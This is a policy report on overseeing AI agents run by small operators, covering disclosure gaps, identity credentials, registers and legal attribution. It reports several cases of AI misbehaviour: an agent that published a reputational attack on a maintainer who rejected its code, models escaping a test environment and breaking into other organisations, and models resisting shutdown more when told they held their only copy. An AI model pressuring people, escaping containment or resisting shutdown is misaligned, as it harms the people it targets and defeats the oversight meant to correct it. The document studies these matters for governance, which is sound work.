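The available figures suggest rapid growth in AI agents, but like the number of registered accounts on Moltbook, they don't show how many agents are running. In a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in mid-2025, 62% said they were at least experimenting with agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) cites this survey but warns that such estimates are prone to hype and conflicts of interest. Of the 30 agent products the index studied, 24 were new or had major agentic updates in 2024 or 2025.

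### Records, expertise and reputation

The Index is also the most detailed source on what agent companies tell the public. Staufer and colleagues began with 95 candidates and kept agents that could carry out most of a task independently, were open to the public and needed no programming skills. Each also had to be prominent, for example through heavy search traffic or a developer worth at least $1 billion. Seven of the researchers then filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all, as of December 31, 2025. They used only public information, ran no tests of their own and had a second person review every entry. The companies had four weeks to send corrections, but only 23% replied, and four sent substantive comments.

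Of the 240 safety fields, eight for each of the 30 agents, 135 had no public information. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. The companies may still have done testing that outsiders could not find.

Within this group, the biggest companies (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft) reported most consistently. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, and the agent company Manus came last, with one field each. But Moonshot is not a small firm, so size can't fully explain the differences.

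An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), used broader criteria that let in agents from academic research groups. *Challenges in Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) reports that it covered 67 agents, and that fewer than 20% of their developers disclosed a formal safety policy. In the later edition, which favoured prominent companies, half of the agents had a published safety framework. This rough comparison is consistent with large companies publishing more, although the difference may also reflect the passage of time or a looser definition. However, Staufer and colleagues say that the academic groups had answered the researchers' enquiries at a high rate, and partly blame their absence for the poor response to the later edition.

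The evidence so far concerns companies that make agents. There is less evidence about operators, the people who run them. Participants in the NIST workshops warned that an organisation without enough AI experts may develop blind spots and become overconfident, which would apply to a one-person business. However, the report also cites a finding that many US federal agencies lack the capacity to oversee algorithms, so large organisations can also be short of experts.

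A small operator may even have an advantage in keeping records. Rao and colleagues describe how large systems scatter their logs over many machines, which makes them hard to put back together. The program that runs the trader's agents handles the full history of every task, and if it is on one computer, she can save everything in one folder. This would take little effort, but she may never do it, since the AI Act does not require it for agents like hers.

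It is also not obvious that a small operator has less reputation at stake than a large provider. A month of bad customer reviews could put her out of business, while OpenAI still has its customers after a widely reported break-in. Operators who use throwaway names, like whoever ran the four Moltbook accounts, are more likely to have nothing to lose, so this concern applies much more to anonymous operators than to small ones.

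### What outsiders can see

A website may have no way of telling that a visitor is an AI agent. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 products and, for 21 of them, found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. Only seven published the stable technical details, such as fixed network addresses, that a website needs to recognise them. Six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically so that a website could verify where they came from.

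These are prominent products, most of them from large or well-funded companies, so large providers' agents can be hard to see too. But once someone becomes suspicious, it is easier to find out who makes them. Amazon objected that Comet, a browser agent from Perplexity, did not identify itself, and it was able to threaten legal action because it knew which company made Comet. If the trader's self-built price agents visited Amazon from her home connection, Amazon might notice the unusual traffic without learning whose it was.

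The Index can't show how common such agents are, because Staufer and colleagues excluded anything that required software engineering. An operator who assembles her own agents also has no product page for a researcher to read. Staufer and colleagues caution that smaller agents may have different patterns of transparency or bring new risks.

If the trader runs an open-weight model on her own machine, no outside company sees her requests, which removes another source of information. A participant in the NIST workshops called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Rao and colleagues also report that identifiers for agents are not yet mature or standardised, and that organisations often don't know which AI services their employees use on personal accounts. For oversight purposes, these employees are small operators too, even when they work for a large company.

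### When a large provider fails

One failure at a large provider can do more harm than thousands of small ones. If a major incident costs €100 million and a typical mistake by a small operator costs €1,000, it takes 100,000 such mistakes to equal it. Serious incidents have already happened at large providers. In the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's models escaped a secure test environment through a previously unknown flaw in other companies' software. McNeil reported that, days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic said its own models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. No small operator in the evidence so far has done anything comparable.

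The AI Office could easily find these companies but may still have had little power to control them. The *New York Times* investigation that Uuk summarises describes enforcement in the Hugging Face case as murky, because the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release.

This is a strong reason for a regulator with 71 people to start with the largest companies, as the AI Office appears to be doing, but it does not make the 17,000 any easier to supervise. A regulator could sensibly accept weak oversight of small operators because each can do only limited damage. This would make less sense if cheap models gained the ability to break into other companies' systems.

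### Sampling and penalties

Tax authorities audit only some taxpayers, and the police check only some drivers. They penalise those they catch so that the rest have a reason to comply. A regulator could treat small operators in the same way.

In the illustration with 100 inspectors, an operator has about a 26% chance of being inspected in any year. The trader's maximum fine for failing to disclose that customers are dealing with AI was €12,000, so her expected penalty is about €3,100 a year if inspectors always notice the breach and always impose the maximum. That is probably enough to make her comply, because adding a disclosure costs almost nothing. With ten times as many operators and no more inspectors, the expected penalty falls to about €310. An authority would normally compensate by raising the fine, which would be the most useful method for supervising large numbers of small firms.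 The AI Act's lower cap on their fines protects them from ruin but prevents this increase.

The trader can also sample her own agents' actions. If she reviews a random 5% of the 8,000 actions in the first illustration, the work takes three hours and 20 minutes instead of 67 hours. If 1% of the actions are wrong, or 80 in a day, she has a 98% chance of catching at least one. If only eight are wrong, the chance falls to about one in three. Sampling therefore usually catches frequent mistakes but often misses rare ones, and a single rare mistake can empty her bank account. She would do better to review every large payment and sample the rest.

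The comparison with tax and traffic has a weakness because there is not yet a register of small operators of agents, or an identifier that lets an agent be traced to its operator. Tax authorities can draw a sample because they have a register of taxpayers, and they can check tax returns against what employers and banks report. Speed cameras work because a number plate can be traced to a registered owner.

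Without them, an authority has to rely mostly on complaints. The Bundesnetzagentur accepts complaints about breaches of the AI Act, but a victim first has to notice the harm. According to research cited by Rao and colleagues, harm spread over thousands of people may be invisible to each of them. A customer who pays 40 cents too much because of a misleading listing is unlikely to file a complaint.

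### Software that checks software

The number of actions to review would matter much less if software did most of the reviewing. Some of this review does not need AI. For example, a few lines of ordinary code can block any payment above €500 or any order for more than 50 units. Such a rule costs almost nothing per action, and because it does not rely on the model, it does not share the model's errors.

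Checking other actions takes judgement, for example to decide whether a reply to a customer promises something the trader can't deliver. A second model could read the whole record of a task, about 26,000 tokens including the instructions, for a little over five cents at Kimi's uncached price. Having a person glance at the result for 30 seconds costs three times as much.

The second model may not detect the errors the first one missed. Suppose again that 80 of 8,000 actions are wrong and that the checker catches 90% of the errors it can recognise. If it can recognise all of them, eight slip through. If it is built on the same model and therefore can't recognise half of them, it misses those 40 and four of the others, so 44 slip through. The checker would still report errors regularly, so the trader might think it was working even though it missed more than half of them.

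The figure of one half is invented, but the conditions for shared errors are common. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their Index depend on three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini. They warn that this creates potential single points of failure, although they did not test how often models make the same mistakes. An operator can reduce the risk by choosing a checker that uses a model from a different family, and nine of the 30 products in the Index let users choose among models from several providers. Rao and colleagues say it is still an open question who should do the monitoring and how to balance automated and human checking.

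### Which premises survive

Supervision takes time for every operator. Software can shorten an inspection and sampling can reduce the number of inspections, but someone still has to decide whom to inspect and act on the findings. Individual actions take up a supervisor's time only when they need human judgement, since spending caps and automated checks can handle much of the routine work.

Agents can multiply faster than inspectors, but it is unknown whether they are doing so. Expertise is probably scarcer in small firms, but they can keep good records and may depend heavily on their reputations.

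Poor visibility is the most serious of the four problems, although many large companies' agents are also hard to recognise. Inspections, fines and complaints all require a person or firm to answer for the agent, and an authority may never find out who is responsible for a self-built one.

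## Tracing an agent's act to a responsible person

Attribution means linking an action to the agent that took it, and linking that agent to the person or firm responsible for the action. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) argues that each link needs its own evidence and that a legal proceeding then joins the two.

Suppose one of the trader's ten customer-service agents emails a rival's customers and falsely tells them that the rival is bankrupt. If all ten agents share one email account and password, any of them could have sent the message, as could a thief who has the password, so the account doesn't link the action to a particular agent. If it is a free account that somebody opened under an invented name, it doesn't link the agent to a person either.

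Shared credentials are common even in large organisations. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations gave agents an identity of their own, while 45.6% had them use shared keys, the passwords that programs use with one another. This may not matter much to the rival. If all ten agents belong to the trader, he can sue her without knowing which one wrote the email. But she needs to know which one it was so that she can fix it.

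### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change to Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected the code. The agent then researched him and published a post of about 1,100 words on its blog that attacked his reputation and tried to shame him into accepting the change. It later posted an apology, but the original post stayed online.

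The post was easy to link to the agent because the agent had submitted its code and linked to the post from the same account on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. Shambaugh's record of the account's activity, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), shows activity at regular intervals, day and night, over 59 hours, with the attack eight hours in. As with the Moltbook accounts that posted on a timer, this pattern suggests software, but it can't establish whether a person had asked for the attack.

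Nobody knew who ran the agent. Shambaugh asked the operator to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred, and suggested a way to prove ownership. The operator would send him a unique key in a message and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts, which would prove that they controlled the account without revealing their name.

The operator came forward about six days after the attack but stayed anonymous. Shambaugh published their explanation on his blog, The Shamblog, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. They had set up OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine, with accounts separate from their own, and told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. They called this a social experiment. Their messages to the agent were mostly five to ten words long, and when it reported a comment, they usually answered with something like "you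 respond, dont ask me". They said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before it appeared.

The operator also shared the file that set the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down when it was right. Shambaugh found none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training in the file. The agent could edit the file, and the operator said they did not know when some of the more combative lines were added.

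Shambaugh put the odds that the agent had acted without direction at 75%, that the operator had ordered or approved the attack at 20%, and that a human had pretended to be an agent at 5%. These are one person's estimates, and he was the target. Which of the three happened matters less for attribution than for AI safety research, since in every case a person started the activity and could have stopped it.

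The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reports that the operator had switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. This would make it harder for any one provider to notice a pattern of abuse. A provider that charged for its model would presumably still have a payment record that could identify the operator, but an outsider would not know which provider to ask.

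The operator confessed anonymously, which left the second link incomplete. Shambaugh could ask the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account then became inactive, but he still had no one to name in a legal claim. He had found clues to the operator's location but did not publish them, to avoid a witch hunt.

### One purchase from credential to revocation

A tracing system would have to be in place before anything goes wrong. Suppose one of the trader's buying agents orders 20 pairs of headphones from a wholesaler at €45 each.

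Before the agent can place an order, the program around the model creates two matching keys, which are very long numbers. The private key stays on the trader's computer. The public key goes to an issuer, which checks the trader's identity and returns the agent identifier. This identifier is a *credential*, a small digital file that ties the public key to her name or to a pseudonym.

She then limits the agent's authority. It may buy only audio equipment, spend up to €1,000 per order and €2,000 per day, and use the credential until Friday. If the agent hands the order to a sub-agent, the sub-agent's limits should be the same or narrower. Otherwise an agent with a €1,000 limit could start a sub-agent with a €10,000 limit.

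When the agent places the order, the program uses the private key to calculate a signature from the exact text of the request. The wholesaler's server checks the signature against the public key. If somebody has changed 20 pairs to 2,000 in transit, the check fails. If the agent itself orders 2,000 pairs, the signature is valid, but the server refuses the order because its €90,000 total exceeds her limit. The model doesn't need access to the private key, so a malicious web page can't trick it into revealing the key.

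The wholesaler keeps the signed order and the credential as evidence that this agent placed the order. The trader keeps the history of the task, which she would need to find out why the agent chose the wrong headphones. A dispute may require both records, but each party holds only one.

On Thursday she finds malware on her computer and asks the issuer to revoke the credential. If the wholesaler checks with the issuer on every order, the thief's next order fails. If it downloads a list of revoked credentials once an hour, the thief can keep ordering for up to an hour. Each wholesaler sees only its own orders, so a thief who went to ten of them could spend €20,000 in a day without exceeding the daily limit of €2,000 at any one. To prevent this, a single company, such as her payment provider, has to count all the orders together.

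The wholesaler in this example already has her payment details and a delivery address in Dublin, so it hardly needs the system to find her. Identifiers help more when an agent only posts, comments or sends messages, as MJ Rathbun did. People also have the most reason to want anonymity in those activities.

### How far the standards have got

Parts of this system exist. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed about 80 sources and judged that SPIFFE, a standard that gives running programs short-lived credentials, was ready for use. With it, the wholesaler could confirm which program sent a request, but not what the trader had allowed that program to do. OAuth, which lets one program act in a user's account without the user's password, can carry such limits from the trader to one agent. It does not cover a longer chain, in which the agent passes the job to a sub-agent, which passes it to another company's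 software. Otsuka and colleagues found no standard in use that could verify such a chain.

The protocols made for agents don't fill this gap. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to tools, leaves identity out of its scope, although it now supports OAuth. A draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, combines existing standards into a fuller design for agents. The draft's security sections were unfinished when Otsuka and colleagues wrote in April 2026.

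Signing a web request is better established, and the IETF published a general standard for it in 2024. But at the end of 2025, ChatGPT Agent was the only product in Staufer and colleagues' Index that signed its requests, so a shop that required signatures would have blocked all the others.

NIST is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) was still seeking views on basic questions in a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026): what information an agent's identity should contain, whether it should last for one task or permanently, and how to issue and revoke keys. Identiverse's conference listing, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses and describes NIST's demonstration project as planned. NCCoE takes comments on a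 rolling basis, according to the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NIST began a series of blog posts on the subject in August with Fisher (2026), *Back to the Future*, and covered design principles in October in Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

Otsuka and colleagues doubt that more engineering alone will close the gaps. The same model can respond differently to the same input, so a credential can't guarantee what an agent will do. This is a reason not to trust an agent on the strength of its credential, but tracing an act to a responsible person doesn't require predicting what the agent will do. A number plate, for example, is useful after an accident even though it can't be used to predict how the driver will behave.

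### Who gets to see the operator's name

The simplest design shows the operator's identity to everyone the agent deals with. In a milder version, which He and colleagues describe as normal industry practice, companies that sell identity software register every agent and tie it to a verified person or organisation. Full disclosure would do the trader little harm, because her shop's name is already public. It would do more harm to someone whose agent asks pharmacies about a medicine or compares divorce lawyers. Every company the agent contacted would learn that person's name, and the companies could combine their records.

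Estonia's government wants to issue each agent a code that identifies the person or company behind it, according to Gizmodo's *Estonia Is Giving AI Agents ‘Personal Identification Codes’*. Prime Minister Kristen Michal wrote that agents need "limited, controllable, and auditable authorizations", for example permission only to view data or to act within a fixed monetary limit. The monetary limit resembles the trader's €1,000 limit. Michal did not give a start date or say how the government would enforce the plan. He also did not define which agents it would cover, so it is unclear whether an agent that a Finnish firm runs for an Estonian customer would need a code.

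China has built a system that withholds the responsible person's name from businesses and splits the information between two state bodies. The Ministry of Public Security runs a national online identity service. Under the ministry's rules for the service, *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025), a person can get an online number that corresponds to their identity but does not contain it in readable form. The State Information Center, part of the national planning agency, keeps the records on agents.

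To link an agent to themselves, a person proves their identity to the ministry's service, partly through a face check. The service sends the State Information Center a reference number and a confirmation that the person is real, but no name. The Center then issues a credential that links the agent's public key to that person's pseudonymous record. The Center can match the agent to the reference number and the ministry can match that number to a name, but neither has both records. A shop that receives the credential learns only that the agent is linked to a verified person.

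To trace an agent, a legal authority must compel the Center to hand over the reference number, and then compel the ministry to match it to a name. For companies, a business registration service replaces the ministry. If the trader had incorporated her business in China, less would be hidden, since company registrations there are largely public.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose something similar without a state agency at the centre. An operator would register with a third party, and the agent would carry a pseudonymous number that works like a licence plate. A shop could ignore the number, check that it exists or ask the registry for more information, depending on how much is at stake. A neutral third party would hold the most sensitive data and release it only through legal process. They argue that companies could start without new legislation.

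| Design | Who learns the name in ordinary use | Who can trace a harmful act | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible identity | Everyone the agent deals with | The harmed person | Companies sell partial versions |
| Estonia | Not announced | The state, by a procedure not yet announced | Planned, with no start date |
| China's split system | No business and neither agency alone | A legal authority that compels both agencies | Built, but no report of a launch |
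| Registry in Hadfield and colleagues | Nobody, unless the agent permits it | The registry, on request or through legal process | Proposal |

He and his colleagues scheduled the Chinese system's public launch for the third quarter of 2026. There seems to be no public report of the launch. Their paper describes the system as working in internal tests but gives no figures on its use. Several of them work for the bodies that built and run the system, which they acknowledge as a conflict of interest.

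Two other Chinese schemes are further along and easily confused with this one. In June 2026, China's standards agency announced seven guidance documents on connecting agents, partly because it considered agents' traceability weak (described in English in SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026)). By late July, organisers had issued more than 2,000 agent identity codes under these documents, according to Yicai's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, runs a separate identity network. In October, Securities Times' *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入* reported that this network was in trial operation and accepting applications. Neither the Yicai nor the Securities Times report mentions dividing a person's identity between two agencies.

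### Whether a legal remedy requires attribution

He and colleagues compare four ways of holding agents accountable. Transparency lets people watch what agents do, reputation lets them avoid agents with a bad record, and prevention blocks harmful acts in advance. Attribution traces a harmful act to a specific person or firm. They claim that only attribution gives a harmed person a legal remedy.

They argue that a victim can see everything an anonymous agent does and still have nobody to sue. The operator may lose future business because of a bad reputation, but that doesn't pay for the damage already done. Prevention will sometimes fail, and victims will then need someone to hold responsible. In the Rathbun case, for example, everybody could read the attack and the agent's whole GitHub history, and the agent's reputation was ruined within days, yet Shambaugh had nobody to sue.

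A victim can get damages only if someone responsible for the agent is identified, since a court needs somebody to order to pay. Some other remedies don't require this. A blog host can remove a false post and a card company can reverse a payment without anyone learning who ran the agent. For a customer who has lost €40, a refund is worth far more than the right to sue. Identifying the operator doesn't guarantee damages either, because the operator may have no money or live in a country whose courts will not cooperate.

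The Chinese design also weakens the other three methods, as He and colleagues concede. A platform that bans one agent can't ban the person behind it, who can link a new agent and return. The operator's bad record doesn't carry over to the new agent. The State Information Center can block all of a person's agents at once, but under the procedures it acts only on a formal request from an authorised government agency. The victim also depends on the authorities, because only they can start a trace. Under a visible-identity system, Shambaugh could have looked up the operator himself.

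### Front men and stolen keys

A front man is someone who lends their identity to an operator who wants to stay hidden. Suppose a fraudster pays a student €200 to pass the Chinese identity check, then links 1,000 agents to the student's record, at a cost of 20 cents per agent. Every trace works as designed but ends at the student. He et al. expect a black market in verified identities because, they say, every earlier system of real-name registration has produced one.

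The system is vulnerable to this because it checks a person's identity once, not for each agent. A face check for every new agent would make the student's job much more tedious, but it would also burden the trader, who would need 40 checks. A less burdensome defence would be to look for people with implausibly many agents, which the State Information Center could do because all of one person's agents share a reference number. Making identity visible would not stop front men any better, since every shop would see the student's name.

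If malware copies the private key from the trader's computer, the thief's orders carry valid signatures from her agent. The records then point to her, and she has to show that she did not place the orders. He and colleagues argue that their system prevents outsiders from linking a false agent to her, but their analysis does not cover a compromised computer, which is probably the most likely way for someone who runs agents at home to lose a key.

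Websites can leak such secrets too, as Moltbook did with the tokens in its open database. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidance on keeping access tokens from attackers, but it is written for organisations, and a sole trader is unlikely to read it. Short expiry dates and low spending limits protect her even if she hasn't read the guidance.

Sub-agents cause a less dramatic problem. In the Chinese system, a sub-agent that uses the same connecting software as its parent also uses the parent's key, so the records don't show which of them acted. If the trader runs one lead agent and 39 sub-agents this way, a trace will reach her but will not show which of the 40 agents placed the order.

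### Agents without an identifier

The operator of MJ Rathbun wanted to stay anonymous and would have had no reason to apply for a credential. In China, linking an agent to a person is voluntary under present law, and nothing in the system stops anyone from running an unlinked one. Websites and other services would create pressure to join by refusing agents without a credential. A law could require registration instead, but people who ignored it would still be hard to find.

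A service that demands credentials from agents has to recognise them, but some agents look like an ordinary browser. If GitHub required a credential only from declared agents, an operator could avoid the rule by not declaring its agent. Requiring one from every account would catch more agents, but millions of human programmers would have to prove who they are, or at least that they are human. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge this burden and want stricter checks only for riskier actions, such as opening a bank account or renting AI chips. Publishing a blog post would probably need no identifier under that standard, so the Rathbun case would turn out much as it did.

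Investigators can sometimes trace an agent that has no identifier. For example, they eventually connected the agents that broke into Hugging Face to OpenAI. But OpenAI is a large company with extensive records, and it did not try to stay anonymous.

*AI agents cannot be governed without their own digital identity* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, argues that rules for agents are unreliable unless the EU builds an identity system for them. The title's claim is too strong for agents like the trader's, which leave invoices and payment records. It is closer to the truth for agents that only publish and send messages, although an identity system would still miss operators who decline to use it.

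### What the state could learn

The privacy objection to agent identifiers is that a tool for tracing harmful agents can also trace harmless ones. An agent that searches, reads and writes for its user all day leaves a fuller record of that person's interests than a phone bill does. If every request carries an identifier, anyone who can match identifiers to names can read that record.

The split between two Chinese agencies protects against some of this. The ministry holds the names and the State Information Center holds the agent records, so a thief who copies one database, or a curious employee at either agency, can't match agents to names. Businesses never receive the names, so they can't sell them. But the State Information Center can combine one person's agents into a single profile, and it needs only one request to the ministry to get that person's name.

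The split offers much less protection against the state, because both agencies belong to it. No technical barrier prevents an authority from compelling both agencies improperly, or in bulk if the law allows it. The system does not notify the person being traced. Each agency may keep a log of its own step, but no oversight body can currently combine the two logs to check a whole trace. He and colleagues acknowledge all these limits and conclude that nobody should deploy such a system where courts do not credibly constrain the authority that does the tracing. They decline to judge whether China meets that condition.

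A cryptographic design would be harder to abuse than the system He and colleagues propose. For example, five institutions could each hold a share of a key, with any three needed to reveal a name, so two corrupt institutions could not reveal one by themselves. He and colleagues accept this, but object that such a design is difficult to run at national scale and that the state would probably appoint all five institutions anyway. The second objection is persuasive where the government already controls its institutions, but weaker where a court, a data protection authority and a civil society group could each hold a share.

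One proposal is to choose between designs by asking whether companies or the state pose the greater threat to the people concerned. Hiding names from businesses makes sense if the main worry is commercial profiling. If the main worry is the state, people should hold their own credentials and decide what to reveal, as in the EU's planned digital identity wallet. But an operator who has caused harm can then refuse to reveal anything. No design can fully hide someone whose agent's actions identify them, such as booking dentist appointments for the same four people every six months.

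### What caller authentication did to robocalls

American telephone companies have already tried to attach reliable identities to automated traffic. Callers could easily display a false number, so Congress passed a law in 2019 that led to mandatory caller authentication under two standards known together as STIR/SHAKEN. The caller's telephone company signs each call and grades it A, B or C. It gives an A if it knows the customer and knows that the customer has the right to use the number, a B if it knows only the customer, and a C if it knows only where the call entered its network.

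The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required large telephone companies to sign calls on their internet-based networks from June 30, 2021. It gave small companies up to two more years to spare them the expense, but shortened the extension for some after finding that small companies originated a disproportionate share of robocalls.

The measured results are mixed. YouMail, which makes call-blocking software, estimated that Americans received about 46 billion robocalls in 2020, 50 billion in 2021, 55 billion in 2023 and 53 billion in 2024. These totals include legal calls such as appointment reminders. Robocall complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, however, fell from about 3.4 million in fiscal year 2021 to 1.1 million in fiscal year 2024. Fewer fraudulent calls may be getting through, or people may have stopped answering and complaining. Regulators also introduced new blocking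 rules and fines during these years, so neither set of figures isolates the effect of the signatures.

A call's signature disappears when the call passes through older equipment that doesn't use internet technology, much as an agent's credential might disappear when a sub-agent or tool fails to pass it on. A signature is also only as reliable as the company that provides it. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The calls displayed someone else's number, but Lingo Telecom, which signed them, had given them an A, the highest rating.

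Investigators still traced the calls to Steve Kramer, a political consultant. Telephone companies record which company handed them each call, and an industry group uses these records to follow a suspicious call back, one company at a time. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million, and Lingo Telecom agreed to pay $1 million.

No comparable arrangement exists for agents, but creating one would not require every agent to carry an identifier. In the Rathbun case, a trace could have started with the network address the agent used to reach GitHub, led to the company that provided the connection or the virtual machine, and ended with that company's customer. Each company would have had to keep the relevant record and provide it on request, and the trace would still not have identified a customer who had paid anonymously.

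## Registering agents and deciding what counts as one

Since operators who want to stay hidden will not apply for a voluntary identifier, some proposals would make registration compulsory. Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that governments should build registration systems for autonomous agents as well as write rules for them. But a law that sets up a register has to define what one entry covers. The trader with 40 agents might need one entry, 40, or a new one for every job her agents do.

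### Four things a register could record

Imagine a busy weekend in her shop. On Friday, one of the price agents copies itself 400 times to check 400 websites at once. On Saturday, she switches a buying agent from Kimi to Fable 5.2 mid-order. On Sunday, two listing agents merge, meaning that one takes over the other's records and the other stops. Throughout the weekend, agents start sub-agents that read a single price and disappear after a fifth of a second.

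If the register records *running programs*, it gains 400 new entries on Friday that are out of date an hour later. The problem is worse for the sub-agents. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, expect that checking a credential against a register would take 100 to 300 milliseconds, so a sub-agent that lasts 200 milliseconds might be gone before the check finished.

Registering *tasks* works better for copies, since 400 programs that share one job need only one entry. But at the 400 tasks a day assumed earlier, the trader would make 146,000 entries a year. She could avoid this by registering a single task called "run my shop", and it is hard to see on what grounds an official could object.

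If the register records *operators*, she has one entry all weekend. This becomes difficult when agents with different operators merge, or when her freelance technician runs agents for ten clients and the register lists him instead of the ten businesses. She also needs her own logs and credentials to identify which of the 40 agents did something, because the register can't show that.

A register of *agent providers* would be the shortest and the easiest to inspect, because one entry could cover thousands of customers. It would miss agents that people build for themselves, unless the law treats the builder as a provider.

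| Event | Running program | Task | Operator | Agent provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 copies | 400 new entries | No change if they share a task | No change | No change |
| New model midway | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Two agents merge | One entry closes | Depends on whether their tasks merge too | No change if both have the same operator | No change if both have the same provider |
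| Sub-agent lasting 0.2 seconds | An entry that outlasts the sub-agent | No change | No change | No change if it comes from the same provider |

The switch to a new model, listed in the table, may change an agent's behaviour more than anything else that happened that weekend, but none of the four registers would show it without an extra field for the model's name and version.

The best unit to register depends on what the register is for. Someone seeking compensation needs to identify the operator, while an authority withdrawing a faulty product needs to identify the provider and the version. Entries for individual programs help with neither, and the credentials described earlier can already distinguish programs. For most purposes, registering operators and requiring them to keep logs would be enough, and would take much less effort than registering every program.

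### Why Arbel and colleagues want to count the agents themselves

Arbel and colleagues, two law professors and a philosopher, agree that the law must connect each action to a human. They call this *thin identity*, and a register of operators would provide much of it. They don't think thin identity is enough, because people use agents to avoid supervising every decision, so nobody may be in a position to prevent a particular harm. They compare relying on it alone to a legal system that could hold Wal-Mart liable when an employee murdered people but could do nothing to the employee.

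They therefore want the law to be able to penalise the agent itself, for example by confiscating money it needs for its task. Their argument requires only that an agent behave as if it were pursuing a goal and change its behaviour when a penalty gets in the way. The agent does not have to be conscious or fear anything.

Such a penalty must fall on the right target, so the law needs *thick identity*, a way of sorting AI programs into lasting units that each have coherent goals. The article illustrates this with twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both twins are content as long as either of them succeeds, punishing only one won't work either, and the law has to treat them as a single unit.

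The 400 copies pose the same problem. If their shared goal is for the trader to find the cheapest headphones, no matter which copy finds them, penalising one copy achieves nothing. If each copy's goal is to find them itself, the copies are 400 rivals. Some evidence suggests that models behave differently depending on whether other copies exist. In Palisade Research tests cited by Arbel and colleagues, models that already resisted being shut down did so more often when researchers told them that the machine held their only copy.

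Researchers cannot yet reliably read an agent's goals from the numbers that make up its model, and two agents can behave alike while pursuing different ends. Arbel and colleagues propose a legal structure meant to make reading an agent's goals unnecessary.

### Companies run by AI

An *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, would be a company that humans own and AI agents run. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, sign contracts, and sue or be sued. Its owner would have to be an identifiable human.

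The trader might set up such a company with €5,000 and give its private master key to her lead agent. The lead agent could then issue her other agents credentials with spending limits, like those described earlier. A national register would hold the matching public keys and could also list the limits. The law would treat anything signed with a valid key as the company's act. The company could not argue that the agent had exceeded its role, because the agent would have no separate legal existence.

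This gives clear answers to the hard cases. The 400 copies act for one A-corp if they use its permissions. An A-corp survives a change of model, just as an ordinary company survives when all its staff leave. A sub-agent that lasts a fifth of a second still leaves its signature in the records. If two agents from different A-corps merge, the new program's acts belong to whichever A-corp's key it uses, and each A-corp presumably keeps its own debts.

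The arrangement described so far provides only thin identity. Arbel and colleagues make the more ambitious claim that A-corps would also become thickly identified agents without anyone having to inspect their goals. They give two reasons, both based on the fact that an agent can do nothing without money and computing power.

One reason is that an agent holding the master key has an incentive to share full control only with agents that have the same goals, because any other agent could spend the company's money on its own ends. In the article's example, one agent has to book a flight to Istanbul and another has to book one to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul agent holds the key, it can let the other book a car to the airport and extend its permissions later if that goes well. The other reason is selection. Some keyholders will mistakenly hand control to agents with conflicting goals, and their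 A-corps will waste money and go under. The A-corps that survive should mostly be those whose agents have compatible goals.

### Whether penalties would reach the agents

Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal incentives, and they invite sceptics to try it. If a model takes a simulated penalty into account, that is some evidence for their view. It is much weaker evidence that agents would organise whole companies around shared goals, a claim the article supports mainly by analogy with human firms.

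The analogy is weakest for short-lived agents. A human employee who causes a loss may be dismissed and remember it for years. The trader's customer-service agent handles one complaint and starts the next with a fresh context, so it may never learn that its company paid damages. The trader could add the company's balance and legal history to every agent's instructions, but then the penalty works because she responded to it, which is what thin identity was meant to achieve.

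Selection is also an unreliable way to make A-corps obey the law. It favours profitable companies, which will be the law-abiding ones only if breaking the law costs more than it earns. An A-corp that cheated customers out of 40 cents at a time without being caught would outgrow an honest competitor. Even when selection works as intended, an A-corp may go under only after customers and suppliers have suffered losses.

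Limited liability makes those losses harder to recover. Arbel and colleagues would generally limit an owner's loss to what she has put into the company. If one of the trader's agents falsely told a rival's customers that the rival was bankrupt, and he lost €90,000 in sales, her A-corp could pay him at most €5,000. Courts could make her pay the rest if she had deliberately underfunded the company or used it for fraud. Arbel and colleagues want courts to be strict about this, and they would accept unlimited liability if it proved necessary. They defend the limit as an incentive to register. But the trader can already limit her liability by forming an ordinary Irish company, so the incentive may not persuade many people like her.

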